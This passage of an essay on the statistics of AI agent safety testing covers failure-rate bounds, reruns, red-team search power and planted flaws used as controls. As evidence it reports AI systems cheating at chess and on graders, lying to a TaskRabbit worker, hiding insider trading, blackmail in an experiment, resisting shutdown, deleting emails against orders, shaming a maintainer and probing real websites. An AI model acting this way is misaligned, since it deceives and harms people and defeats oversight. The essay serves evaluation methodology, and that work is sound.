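| True failure rate | Chance that 20 runs are all clean | Clean runs needed for a 95% bound at this rate | Expected failures in a million runs |
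|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 | 100,000 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 29,956 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 99.98% | 299,572 | 10 |

The run counts follow the rule of three, so ruling out a failure rate one-tenth as high takes ten times as many runs. *ANI-Gamut* sets its run counts from the failure rate it wants to rule out, and calls for a few hundred runs in each configuration to claim that an agent does damage in less than 1% of cases. Showing that a rate is far below 0.1% by plain sampling would take too many runs for most agent tests, so testers need other methods.

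A tester who budgets for exactly 299 runs needs every run to succeed. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 runs to support the same claim, and one that allows two needs 628.

The tester has to choose one of these plans beforehand. Suppose someone plans 299 runs but, if exactly one fails, extends the test to 473 and passes the agent if there are no more failures. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% then has a 7.6% chance of passing after either 299 or 473 runs, although each plan on its own keeps that chance just under 5%.

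### How far a clean result should move belief

Often the question is whether the agent has improved. Say the old version of the payments agent failed in 10% of runs, and its developers believe they have halved that. Kaur treats such questions with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. For n clean runs, with the higher failure rate on top, it is

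Λ₀ = [(1 − p_high) / (1 − p_low)]^n.

Multiplying the odds one gave the higher rate before the test by Λ₀ gives the odds after it.

Kaur wrote the paper alone and works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company. The formulas are simple, as Kaur acknowledges, and anyone can recompute the results. The assumed failure rates are more open to dispute because there are few published rates for leading models.

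Twenty runs without a failure are 0.34 times as likely if the failure rate is 10% as if it is 5%. Someone who began with even odds between the two rates should now put the probability of the higher one at 25%. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.90, and the probability of the higher rate only falls from 50% to 47%. The improvement halves the failure rate in both cases, but when the rate starts at 1%, twenty clean runs are likely with or without the improvement.

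The next table lists how many clean runs are needed to divide the odds of the higher rate by 2, 10 or 100. Kaur's figures are in the last three columns, and the first column comes from the same formula.

| Odds of the higher rate divided by | 10% against 5% | 1% against 0.5% | 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.01% against 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10 | 43 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
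| 100 | 86 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur uses the costs of the two possible mistakes to work out how much a test should reduce the odds that an agent is bad. If releasing a bad agent costs L times as much as delaying a good one, release makes sense only when the odds that the agent is bad are at most 1/L. If the odds start even and L is 100, the test has to divide them by 100. Twenty clean runs divide the odds of a 10% failure rate against a 5% one by about 3. Starting from even odds, they therefore justify release only if a bad release would cost less than about three times as much as an unnecessary delay, which seems unlikely for a company that would have to refund stolen payments.

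The same method works when some runs fail. Each failure takes the place of one clean run and multiplies the ratio by p_high/p_low, which is 2 here. The ratios below are for 20 runs, and values above 1 favour the higher rate.

| Failures in 20 runs | 10% against 5% | 1% against 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 3.65 |

If an agent's failure rate is either 5% or 10%, one failure in 20 runs slightly favors the lower rate. An agent with a 5% rate should fail once in 20 runs on average, and one with a 10% rate should fail twice. If the rate is either 0.5% or 1%, one failure clearly favors the higher rate, while 20 runs without a failure provide almost no evidence either way.

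Somewhere between these cases, a clean result and a single failure carry equally strong evidence in opposite directions. Kaur calculates this crossing point as

p ≈ ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)],

where p is the higher rate and r is the lower rate as a fraction of it. For a halving, this comes to about 0.69/n. The crossing point is 3.5% with 20 runs, 0.13% with 520 and 0.0007% with 100,000. Below it, the single failure is the stronger evidence. Above it, the clean result is.

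Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks. In Kaur's example, which compares failure rates of 1% and 0.5% over 520 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. But both results favour the lower rate there, the clean one more strongly. Once the higher rate reaches twice the crossing point, a single failure is no longer evidence for it, and beyond that a failure favours the lower rate, as in the middle row of the table for 10% against 5%. With 520 prompts, this change comes at about 0.27%, well below the 1% in the example. A clean result outweighs a failure that counts against the agent only when the higher rate is in a narrow range, from 3.5% to about 7% for 20 runs.

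These ratios all compare two failure rates fixed in advance. Comparing two agents by testing both is harder, because both rates are uncertain. Kaur finds that an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per model. By the same approximation, detecting a fall from 10% to 5% requires about 340 runs per agent.

### When 20 runs are fewer than 20 trials

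The calculations so far are valid only if the runs are independent. Suppose the 20 runs come from five scenarios, each in four near-copies that differ only in supplier name and invoice amount. If the copies of a scenario always succeed or fail together, the 20 runs amount to only five independent trials, and the 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%.

Usually copies agree more often than unrelated runs would, but not always. Survey statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation ρ, which is 0 when runs in the same group are no more alike than any others and 1 when they always agree. It is the same quantity as the share of variance that Mustahsan and colleagues measured between questions. With groups of m runs, the design effect and the effective sample size are

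DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ and n_eff = n / DEFF.

Even a small correlation within large groups makes a test much less precise. With 25 prompts from each template and ρ = 0.1, Kaur calculates a design effect of 3.4, so the test is as precise as one with 29% as many independent prompts.

The table shows 20 clean runs, in five groups of four, at different values of ρ. The two middle values are the lowest and highest that Mustahsan and colleagues found on GAIA, a benchmark of tool-use questions. They are only illustrative here, because the study measured agreement between repeats of the same question and looked at correct answers, not safety failures.

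| ρ | Effective sample size | 95% bound from the effective sample size | 95% bound from a beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| 0.304 | 10.5 | 25% | 21% |
| 0.774 | 6.0 | 39% | 35% |
| 1 | 5 | 45% | 45% |

The last column comes from a model in which each scenario has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. The two methods differ because the design effect corrects the variance of an average, whereas the zero-failure bound depends on the probability of seeing no failures. Kaur therefore advises against putting an effective sample size into the exact formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends reporting the ordinary exact bound alongside one from a model of the dependence.

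Neither method can estimate ρ from a test with no failures. If all 20 runs succeed, repeat runs of the same scenario agree perfectly, but so do runs of different scenarios, so the tester can't tell ρ = 0 from ρ = 1. The tester has to take ρ from earlier tests of similar agents or report the bound for several values. When the results do vary, estimating ρ takes many repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues found that their estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs per question on structured tasks and needed at least 32 on complex ones.

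More repeats of the same scenarios soon stop helping. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of scenarios divided by ρ. With five scenarios and ρ = 0.304, that limit is about 16, even if the tester runs each scenario a thousand times. For a fixed budget, adding scenarios is better. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs and five times as much variance between questions as within them. Running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten questions 40 times each.

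One of the formulas they recommend doesn't account for this. It calculates the standard error of an agent's accuracy from the total number of runs, as if all of them were independent. They ran GPT-5 on each of the 26 hardest GAIA questions 64 times, and it was right 44.2% of the time. The formula gives a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. If the 26 questions are meant to represent hard questions in general, the standard error is nearly 8 points, using their estimate of ρ for that test, 0.629. The smaller figure is reasonable only for someone who cares about just those 26 questions.

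To calculate the design effect, the tester also has to know what the groups are. Runs can belong to the same group because they share a template, a simulated website, a model version, or a judge that always overlooks the same kind of failure. If all 20 runs share one of these, they form a single group, and comparing them with each other won't reveal the shared influence.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how a hidden cause can make a calculation about repeated attempts wrong. For example, a harmful task might have two stages, and a condition such as a leaked password might hold in 1% of deployments and let the agent pass both. A tester who tries each stage separately in fresh deployments will find that the agent passes each one 1% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10,000 for the whole task, but the agent will complete it in 1 in 100 deployments.

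Even without a hidden cause, the same clean record can support very different claims about deployment. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalyse a 2024 test in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models attempted a four-stage task, starting ten times from a prepared state at each stage. Success would have been the worrying outcome, and every run failed. They ask how many attempts a deployed agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is 185 if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but ten if it keeps the stages it has passed. Both figures assume that an agent is no more likely to pass a stage it reached by itself than one it started from, which the test did not check.

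### What was a trial for Claude 2?

Anthropic's July 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how easy it is to lose track of what counts as one trial. According to Kaur, the card reports results for 328 held-out prompts. In four cases, the model's response was more harmful than a fixed refusal used as the reference. If each prompt is one trial, the rate is 4/328, or 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

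But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The rate per response is closer to what a deployment decision needs, because users receive responses. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% in this test. If the scoring worked some other way, such as by averaging the five responses, that range is unjustified. The card also says that the model went wrong in about half of its responses to one of the flagged prompts, so sampling that prompt only once could have produced either result.

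Kaur also reviewed nine public reports on leading models from 2023 to 2025, including this one. Only one result in them included exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials, and none of the reports gave the correlation between trials.

Tests have since become larger. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model check them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. If one of those behaviours had never appeared and every session were an independent draw, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.07%. If the sessions were instead 41 near-copies of each of 100 scenarios, and the copies of a scenario always gave the same result, the bound would be 3%.

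## If the search found a failure: what one case establishes

In one of the two failures in version B of the payments example, the agent paid a forged invoice. Suppose the tester wrote that invoice by hand and reworded it after each refusal until the agent paid. The count of 2 in 20 then cannot be used to estimate the failure rate, but the payment still disproves the absence claim, "No email or web page can make the agent send an unauthorised payment".

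A claim that something never happens is false if it happens once, however the tester found the case. This is consistent with the formula for biased selection, in which a failure rate of zero gives an expected share of zero however strong the selection is. A biased search can make failures look far more common than they are, but it can't find genuine failures in a population that has none.

The forged invoice also refutes a robustness claim if the claim covers that kind of email. If a company promised that its agent would withstand a skilled attacker who had a week to write emails, and the tester needed two days, the company was wrong. A claim that failures are rare can still be true if such invoices are rare enough.

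### Rates, rankings and trends

Finding one failure shows that the failure rate is above zero, but not how far above. It also doesn't show which of two agents fails more often, because the chance of finding a failure depends on how hard the tester looks. Suppose two agents are equally vulnerable, and each probe has a 1% chance of making either one fail. A tester who sends 50 independent probes to the first agent has a 39% chance of finding a failure. Sending 300 to the second raises the chance to 95%, so the second agent will probably get the worse reputation.

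Chouldechova and colleagues liken this mistake to a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. No sample size would make that comparison fair, because the two numbers measure different things. Comparing two agents is unfair for the same reason if one faced a week of tailored attacks and the other faced a fixed list, or if the attack scores allow more attempts for one agent than for the other.

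For the same reason, a series of failures found by searching doesn't establish a trend. If a company finds one failure in January and six in June, its agent may have got worse, or the company may have hired more testers.

### Confirming the failure

A failure disproves the claim that an agent never does something only if the failure is real, and searches turn up many false alarms. The tester should first confirm from the logs that the action took place. For the payments agent, this means finding the transfer in the bank ledger. The agent's own report isn't enough, even if it confesses, because the confession is also text the model generates in response to an accusation.

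The judge that labelled the run a failure may also be wrong. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) discusses a study of models that cheat when playing chess against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of its games, which is hard to mistake for anything but cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. A model that simply played badly could meet that definition.

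When a language model is the judge, Pilditch and colleagues advise reviewers to inspect the passages it relied on and how it produced its analysis. Scores can also be wrong in the agent's favour. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the logs of its own agent tests and found several cases of cheating. Some agents got hold of a task's solution, and others exploited the way the test was graded.

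A failure can also come from the test environment. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, from August 2026, describes a hacking test in which engineers invented a name for the target company. The name happened to match a real web domain, and the test environment had internet access. The instructions listed the internal addresses of the model's target, and in the vast majority of runs the model stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful, models tried to get into the real site.

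Those attempts still happened, but the faulty set-up narrows the claim they support. They show that a model told to attack a fictional company can go after a real one with the same name, but not that it would attack a site it had identified as a bystander's.

A control run helps locate the fault. The payments tester can replace the forged invoice with a genuine one and change nothing else. If the money still goes to the wrong account, the forgery has little to do with it, and the cause may be the payment software or a general weakness of the agent. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a similar control for experiments in which a model resists being shut down. Researchers often give the model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down. The control would give it conflicting instructions about something unrelated to shutdown, such as which dessert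 to recommend, to see whether it wavers just as much, as it might.

Finally, the tester has to ask whether the scenario could arise in use. In an Anthropic experiment, a model learned from emails that an employee was having an affair and used this for blackmail. Summerfield and colleagues point out that, by Anthropic's own account, the scenario put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways to reach its goal. The experiment shows that the model can write a blackmail message, but a company deciding whether to give the model an email account also needs to know whether a similar situation could arise in its own offices.

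A forged invoice passes this test easily. The case would fail if the agent paid only because its instructions told it to settle every bill without checking, since no customer would write that. A rare scenario can still happen, especially when an attacker can create it on purpose.

### How strong a reproduced find is

Kaur puts a number on such evidence by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the model can produce the harmful output with some method of drawing it out. Under the other, no method would work. Let ε be the probability that the tester's procedure would report a reproduced failure even though the model is incapable of it. The likelihood ratio in favour of the first hypothesis is then about

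Λ′ = 1/ε.

The 1 in the numerator approximates the probability that the procedure would find the failure in a model capable of it. If the procedure would succeed only 30% of the time, the ratio is 0.3/ε, which is still large when false positives are rare. The table shows how finding the failure changes the belief of someone who started out 99% sure that the agent could not fail in this way.

| False-positive probability ε | Likelihood ratio 1/ε | Probability after the find that the agent can fail |
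|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9% |
| 1% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 91% |

The probability ε covers the whole search, including every run the tester looked through before finding something. Suppose a judge model wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 1,000, and the tester runs it on 1,000 transcripts. The chance of at least one false alarm is 63%, so an unchecked flag has a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.6. If a human reader then rejects 99% of false flags, ε falls to about 1% and the maximum ratio rises to about 100.

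Rerunning the scenario reduces ε only for errors that vary from run to run. A judge that mistakes refunds for payments will do so in all 50 reruns, and a simulated bank with a faulty ledger will have the same fault each time. Reruns therefore don't replace the checks on the judge and the environment.

Kaur warns against using 1/ε to belittle clean results. A result of zero harmful outputs from 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%. A reproduced find with a ratio of around 100 looks about 18 times as strong as that clean result when the logarithms of their ratios are compared. Kaur calls the comparison invalid because the find is evidence about whether the model can do something, while the clean result is evidence about how often it does. One harmful output in the 520 would also be evidence about how often, and its ratio for the same two rates is 1.54, only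 about 1.7 times as strong as the clean result on the same logarithmic measure.

### Fifteen failures in 50 reruns

To rerun the forged-invoice scenario, the tester restores the inbox, the agent's memory and the account balances to their original state, keeps the same model version and instructions, and starts the agent again. Suppose 15 of 50 reruns end in an unauthorised payment. The conditional failure rate (the failure rate from this starting point) is then about 30%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 45%.

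A search found the scenario, but the reruns are a fair sample of what the agent does in that scenario. They don't show how it handles other invoices.

The tester has to leave the discovery run out of the count. It is in the tester's hands only because it failed, so it would be a failure whatever the conditional rate was. Adding it here would change little, from 15/50 to 16/51, or 31%. With few reruns, the error can be enormous. Suppose a tester tries many scenarios, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and gives any that fails four reruns. The reruns alone give the right answer on average. If the tester includes the discovery run, the average is

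(1 + 4 × 0.01) / 5 = 21%.

If a failure doesn't recur in any of 50 reruns, the 95% upper bound on the conditional rate is 5.8%. The successful reruns don't disprove a transfer that the tester has already confirmed in the ledger, since an agent that fails in 1% of runs from that starting point has about a 60% chance of completing 50 without a failure. But the existence claim now depends entirely on the records of one run, so those records have to be reliable.

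The tester also has to say where the reruns began. Restarting from just before the failure, for example when the agent has already opened the invoice, saves time but can give a higher failure rate than starting from the beginning. If 30% of runs restarted there fail, but only one in five full runs gets that far, then 6% of full runs fail this way.

### From one scenario to a minimum overall rate

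The overall failure rate is the sum, over all scenarios, of how often each occurs multiplied by how often the agent fails in it. No term in that sum can be negative. If w is the share of real runs that begin with the scenario the tester found, and c is the conditional failure rate, then

overall failure rate ≥ w × c.

If the forged-invoice scenario occurs once in 10,000 runs, the overall rate is at least about 0.0001 × 0.30, or 3 in 100,000. The interval for c puts this minimum between 1.8 and 4.5 in 100,000. At a million runs a day, the agent would make about 30 unauthorised payments daily from this scenario alone. These figures don't set an upper limit on the overall rate, because the agent may also fail in scenarios the tester never tried.

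The least certain number is usually w. Suppose the company searched 30,000 past runs and found the scenario in three of them. That is one in 10,000, but the 95% interval runs from about one in 48,000 to one in 3,400. Multiplying the low ends of both intervals gives a cautious minimum of about 4 in a million, roughly an eighth of the first figure. More reruns would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only three logged cases.

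The minimum also depends on how the tester defines the scenario. The exact inbox used in the test, with the same names and dates, will never occur again, so a definition that narrow makes w practically zero. If the definition is broader, such as "an email from a known supplier with new bank details", the company can look up w. But the 30% came from one email that the tester had reworded until it worked, and other emails of that kind may fool the agent much less often. If only a tenth of them are as effective, and the agent handles the others correctly, the minimum falls to 3 in a million.

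Without a figure for w, finding one failure supports only the claim that the failure rate is above zero. That may still be enough for a release decision if an attacker can send the scenario at will, because the attacker then decides how often it occurs.

### The case against anecdotes

Summerfield and colleagues at the AI Security Institute think that researchers who study AI scheming have concluded too much from single cases. Scheming means that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Summerfield and colleagues compare the research on it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

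A chimpanzee named Washoe, who had learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan for the first time. Researchers collected such moments but did not work out how often they would occur by chance. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to prove that his own chimpanzee could use language, later documented its interactions with its trainers and counted its signs. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs, and funding for the field collapsed after he published.

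Washoe did sign "water bird", and no later analysis changed that. But it was doubtful that the two signs showed she had language. An animal that signs more or less at random in the hope of food will sometimes hit on an apt combination, so in Kaur's terms ε was high. Similarly, "the agent sent $4,000 to the wrong account" does not establish "the agent schemed to steal $4,000". The bank ledger can confirm the transfer, but the claim of scheming needs evidence about why the agent made it, since carelessness, a misread instruction or an unlucky draw could all produce the same transfer.

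The best-known anecdote about AI scheming comes from the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4. The model reportedly tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. It pretended to be a blind person. Retellings often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model, which couldn't do so itself. The prompts and the transcript are not public, so readers can't tell whether anyone hinted at the lie. The story may well refute the claim that GPT-4 never deceives a person, but it doesn't support the popular version, in which the model came up with the idea of hiring a human and carried it out on its own.

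Selective retelling can distort careful work too. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn built a simulated stock trader that acted on an insider tip and hid this from its manager. They called the result an existence proof and declined to estimate how likely the behaviour was in practice. Summerfield and colleagues note that such caveats do not stop others from citing a result as stronger evidence than it is. They recommend that researchers publish anecdotes with a count of how often the behaviour occurred and a clear description of the circumstances.

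The main defence of anecdotes is that nobody can measure the frequency of a problem they haven't thought of. Someone has to see an agent forward a tax document to a stranger before anyone can write a test for it. Some failures are also serious enough that their frequency hardly matters. If one unauthorised transfer could bankrupt a customer, the company should fix the cause before it knows whether the rate is one in a thousand or one in a million.

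Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can highlight worst cases and that rapid progress sometimes justifies publishing early, but they still want replication. A tennis player who calls an opponent's good serve out may be a cheat or may have made one mistake, and we can only find out which by looking at the player's other calls. They also argue against accepting weaker evidence when the stakes are high, because this invites groupthink and discredits the whole field if the alarms prove false.

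Much of this dispute goes away once the tester has rerun the scenario. A tester who sees 15 failures in 50 reruns has answered the tennis objection for that scenario, and the reruns usually take far less work than finding it did. High stakes can then justify acting on a confirmed failure of unknown frequency, as the defenders say, but they don't justify skipping the reruns. Nor do they justify acting on a failure in a scenario that could never arise. Almost any agent will probably do something terrible in a sufficiently artificial situation, so a rule that blocked release over one such case would probably block almost every agent.

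### Incidents outside the test

When a failure is found in ordinary use, nobody has to argue that it could arise there. To find such failures, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, collected 3,391,950 posts on X that mentioned AI and contained a screenshot or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model reduced these to 183,420 possible reports. A stronger model scored each report from 0 to 9, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging duplicates left 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

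In one incident, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated orders to stop. In the highest-scoring incident, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post shaming him. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call such cases "real-world proofs of existence" because researchers had previously documented the behaviours mainly in experiments.

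Some incidents are better documented than others. The maintainer wrote his own account of the matplotlib case, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not tell it to do anything like what it did. Most of the others depend on a screenshot, which a user can fake or take out of context. Of the 698 incidents, 516 received the lowest passing score, which under the scoring rules means that the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or there were doubts about credibility. The matplotlib case is better evidence that a failure can happen than hundreds of these low-scoring incidents.

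The monthly count rose from 65 to 319, or 4.9 times. The number of incidents that reach such a collection is roughly

number of agent runs × failure rate × share of failures that users post.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues observed only the product of the number of runs, the failure rate and the chance that a user posts about a failure. If the number of runs doubled and users became 2.45 times as likely to post what went wrong, the count of reports would rise 4.9-fold with no change in the failure rate. They compared the count with all possible reports of scheming, which rose 1.7-fold, and with negative posts about AI, which rose 1.3-fold. This makes it less likely that the count rose simply because people were talking more about AI, but it doesn't correct for increased use of agents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that greater use and better reporting may explain part of the rise.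 Rates measured in real coding sessions avoid this problem because they also count the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

Victims of an incident can sometimes check it against their own records. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026, in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff. The agents, which were taking part in an alignment evaluation involving an outside company, Trajectory Labs, accessed no private data. Nobody can dismiss the events as simulated, because the target was a real organisation. But a website's owner sees only the agents that visit it. To calculate how often agents behave this way, Epoch AI would need to know how many runs the evaluation included and how many of them left other people's sites alone. The three events may also share a single cause, since they came from one evaluation.

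Outsiders have even less evidence. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) worked from traces in a Portuguese web archive and a public website-scanning service. They found two crude, unsuccessful hacking attempts against a US Department of Education data site and Canada's national library and archives. They write that the culprits "appear" to be AI agents, a caution that someone with the agents' own logs would not need. They also cannot count the agents that used the same services without attacking anyone.

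The AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed 122 of its own test runs and found 19 cases, spread over 10 runs, in which an agent had gone beyond the limits of the test. That is 8% of runs, but the cases were not independent, because most of them came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent over four days in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 cases in 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two in 35. The ranking is less clear when separate episodes are counted instead of cases, with closer to a handful for Mythos 5 and one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

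## If the search found nothing: absence and robustness

In version A of the payments example, none of the 20 runs fails. Suppose the tester was hunting for failures, writing traps for the agent and adjusting them along the way. The company would like to conclude that the agent has no such failures. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra warned against this in 1972, writing that program testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

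*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Dijkstra's maxim, points out that Dijkstra himself allowed two exceptions. If a program accepts only a finite set of inputs, a tester can try them all. Even if the set is infinite, the tests show that the program handles the inputs they covered. Neither exception helps much with an agent. Nobody can try every email a stranger might write, and because an agent's behaviour is partly random, one clean run on an email doesn't rule out a failure on the same email in a later run.

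Exhaustive testing can still work on the ordinary software around the agent. Suppose the payment system only allows transfers to 400 approved suppliers, and the agent has to pick one from a menu. A tester can pick each entry once and check that the money goes to the right account. If all 400 work and the agent has no other way to move money, it can't pay a stranger, whatever instructions the email contains, though it could still pay the wrong supplier.

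An empty search is evidence about the agent only to the extent that the search would have found the flaw if there was one. This depends heavily on who is searching. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated computer network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had AI models attack the network with their cyber safeguards disabled, so in this test the models were the searchers, and the network was what they searched. GPT-5.6 Sol did not get through in any attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra got through in every completed run. Someone who had seen only GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts might have called the network secure, although it had weaknesses that better searchers could find.

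### The weight of an empty search

Kaur gives a formula for this. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign finds a failure in an unsafe agent, and q₀ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable agent. If the campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio for "unsafe" against "acceptable" is

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

An acceptable agent may fail occasionally, so q₀ need not be zero. The table shows how an empty campaign changes the belief of someone who initially thought the agent was equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable. Kaur chose the values in the first two rows to illustrate the formula and did not measure them.

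| q₁ | q₀ | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the agent is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1/9 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 2/3 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5/9 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 10/11 | 48% |

The campaigns in the first two rows are equally good at catching unsafe agents, but the one with a q₀ of 0.85 also finds something wrong with most acceptable agents, perhaps because the testers count every trivial slip. An empty result from that campaign is unlikely for either kind of agent, so it does little to tell them apart. Even five such independent campaigns, all empty, give a ratio of about 1/8, which is weaker evidence than one empty campaign with a q₀ of 0.1.

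A search campaign that discriminates well between unsafe and acceptable agents can be much more efficient than plain sampling. If an unsafe agent fails in 0.1% of runs and an acceptable one in 0.05%, plain sampling would need about 4,400 clean runs to reach a likelihood ratio of 1/9.

Testing an absence claim means comparing against an agent that never fails. With such an agent, the campaign can find a "failure" only through a false alarm, so q₀ is close to zero and the ratio is close to 1 − q₁. The ratio reaches zero only if the search was certain to catch the flaw (q₁ = 1). Dijkstra's maxim is therefore right about certainty, but finding nothing is still strong evidence that the flaw isn't there if the search would have caught it 99 times in 100.

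Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, cites a stricter argument by Hamlet and Taylor about fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. They argue that even if a year of fuzzing finds no vulnerability, the tester can't report any degree of confidence that none exists. They have a point when q₁ is unknown, because q₁ is near zero for a flaw that the fuzzer's inputs never reach, and the length of the search doesn't reveal whether there is such a flaw.

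### Why a hundred probes are one trial

The probes in an adaptive campaign count as one trial because they all depend on the same tester's ideas about where to look, and so tend to succeed or fail together.

Suppose an unsafe version of the payments agent has only one weakness, which involves calendar invitations, and a tester has a 60% chance of thinking of them. A tester who does will aim all 100 probes at them, and because each probe has a 5% chance of working, the campaign will almost certainly succeed. A tester who doesn't will never find the weakness, so about 40% of campaigns will find nothing even though the agent is unsafe.

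Averaged over both kinds of tester, each probe has a 3% chance of working. Someone who treats the probes as 100 independent trials will calculate that an unsafe agent passes them all with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the alternative is an agent with no weakness, they will take the empty campaign as evidence of about 21 to 1 that the agent has no weakness, when the correct figure is 2.5 to 1.

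Raising the number of probes from 100 to 1,000 hardly changes this, because a tester who hasn't thought of calendar invitations in the first 100 keeps sending other things. Adding a second tester who starts afresh helps more. If the two testers' ideas are independent, an unsafe agent passes both campaigns only 16% of the time. If they trained together and work from the same list of known tricks, the figure could be close to the original 40%.

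Adaptive probing is still useful, because a tester who learns from each refusal is more likely to find the weakness than one who sends the same 100 emails to every agent. This means a higher q₁, but it is a mistake to claim both the higher q₁ and the larger sample size.

### Testing the testers

Kaur asks testers to estimate q₁ with a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability or flaw. The testers run their procedure on it and record how often they succeed. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but that almost none report the success rate, and argues that without it, nobody can tell how much evidence an empty search provides.

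A company can make a positive control for the payments agent by planting a flaw. For example, it could add a line to the agent's instructions to accept any change of bank details that comes with a purchase order number. It then gives the red team several versions of the agent without revealing which, if any, have planted flaws, because testers who know a flaw exists will keep looking longer than they otherwise would.

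If ten independent campaigns all find the planted flaw, the 95% lower bound on q₁ is 74%. At that bound, with a q₀ of 0.1, the likelihood ratio is 0.29, so an empty search would cut the odds by a factor of about 3.5. It would be conclusive if q₁ were 100%, the natural estimate from ten successes in ten campaigns. Showing with 95% confidence that q₁ is at least 0.9 takes 29 campaigns without a miss. At two working days each, that is almost 12 weeks of red-teaming before anyone tests the real agent.

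Planting several flaws in one agent takes less work. Suppose one campaign finds eight of ten planted flaws and no real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the campaign had about a 20% chance of missing a single real flaw and about a 4% chance of missing two independent ones. This is decent evidence that the agent doesn't have many flaws, but weak evidence that it has none. The result also comes from only one campaign, and a different team might have found four of the ten.

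A bigger worry is that real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. The company can only plant flaws it has thought of, and the testers have probably thought of them too. The estimate of q₁ then applies to familiar flaws and is too high for unfamiliar ones. Kaur notes that the estimate is also too high if the real agent behaves better when it recognises a test.

Estimating q₀ is even harder because it requires an agent already known to be acceptable. When there is no good estimate, Kaur suggests using an upper limit, which is cautious because a higher q₀ brings the ratio closer to 1. Leaving q₀ out is the same as setting it to zero, which makes an empty search look as convincing as possible.

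### Does passing the hard cases mean passing the easy ones?

Testers who have found nothing sometimes argue that an agent that resists their worst traps will surely handle ordinary email. If they are right, they can make a claim about ordinary use without sampling it. The argument requires that

failure rate on the tested cases ≥ failure rate in use.

If the tested kind of case is at least as hard on average as the cases the agent meets in use, any upper limit on its failure rate also applies in use. For example, if the 20 traps are a random draw from a large pool and none of them works, the 95% upper bound of 13.9% for the pool also holds for the agent's daily work. The condition concerns averages, so it can hold even if a few ordinary emails are harder than most of the traps.

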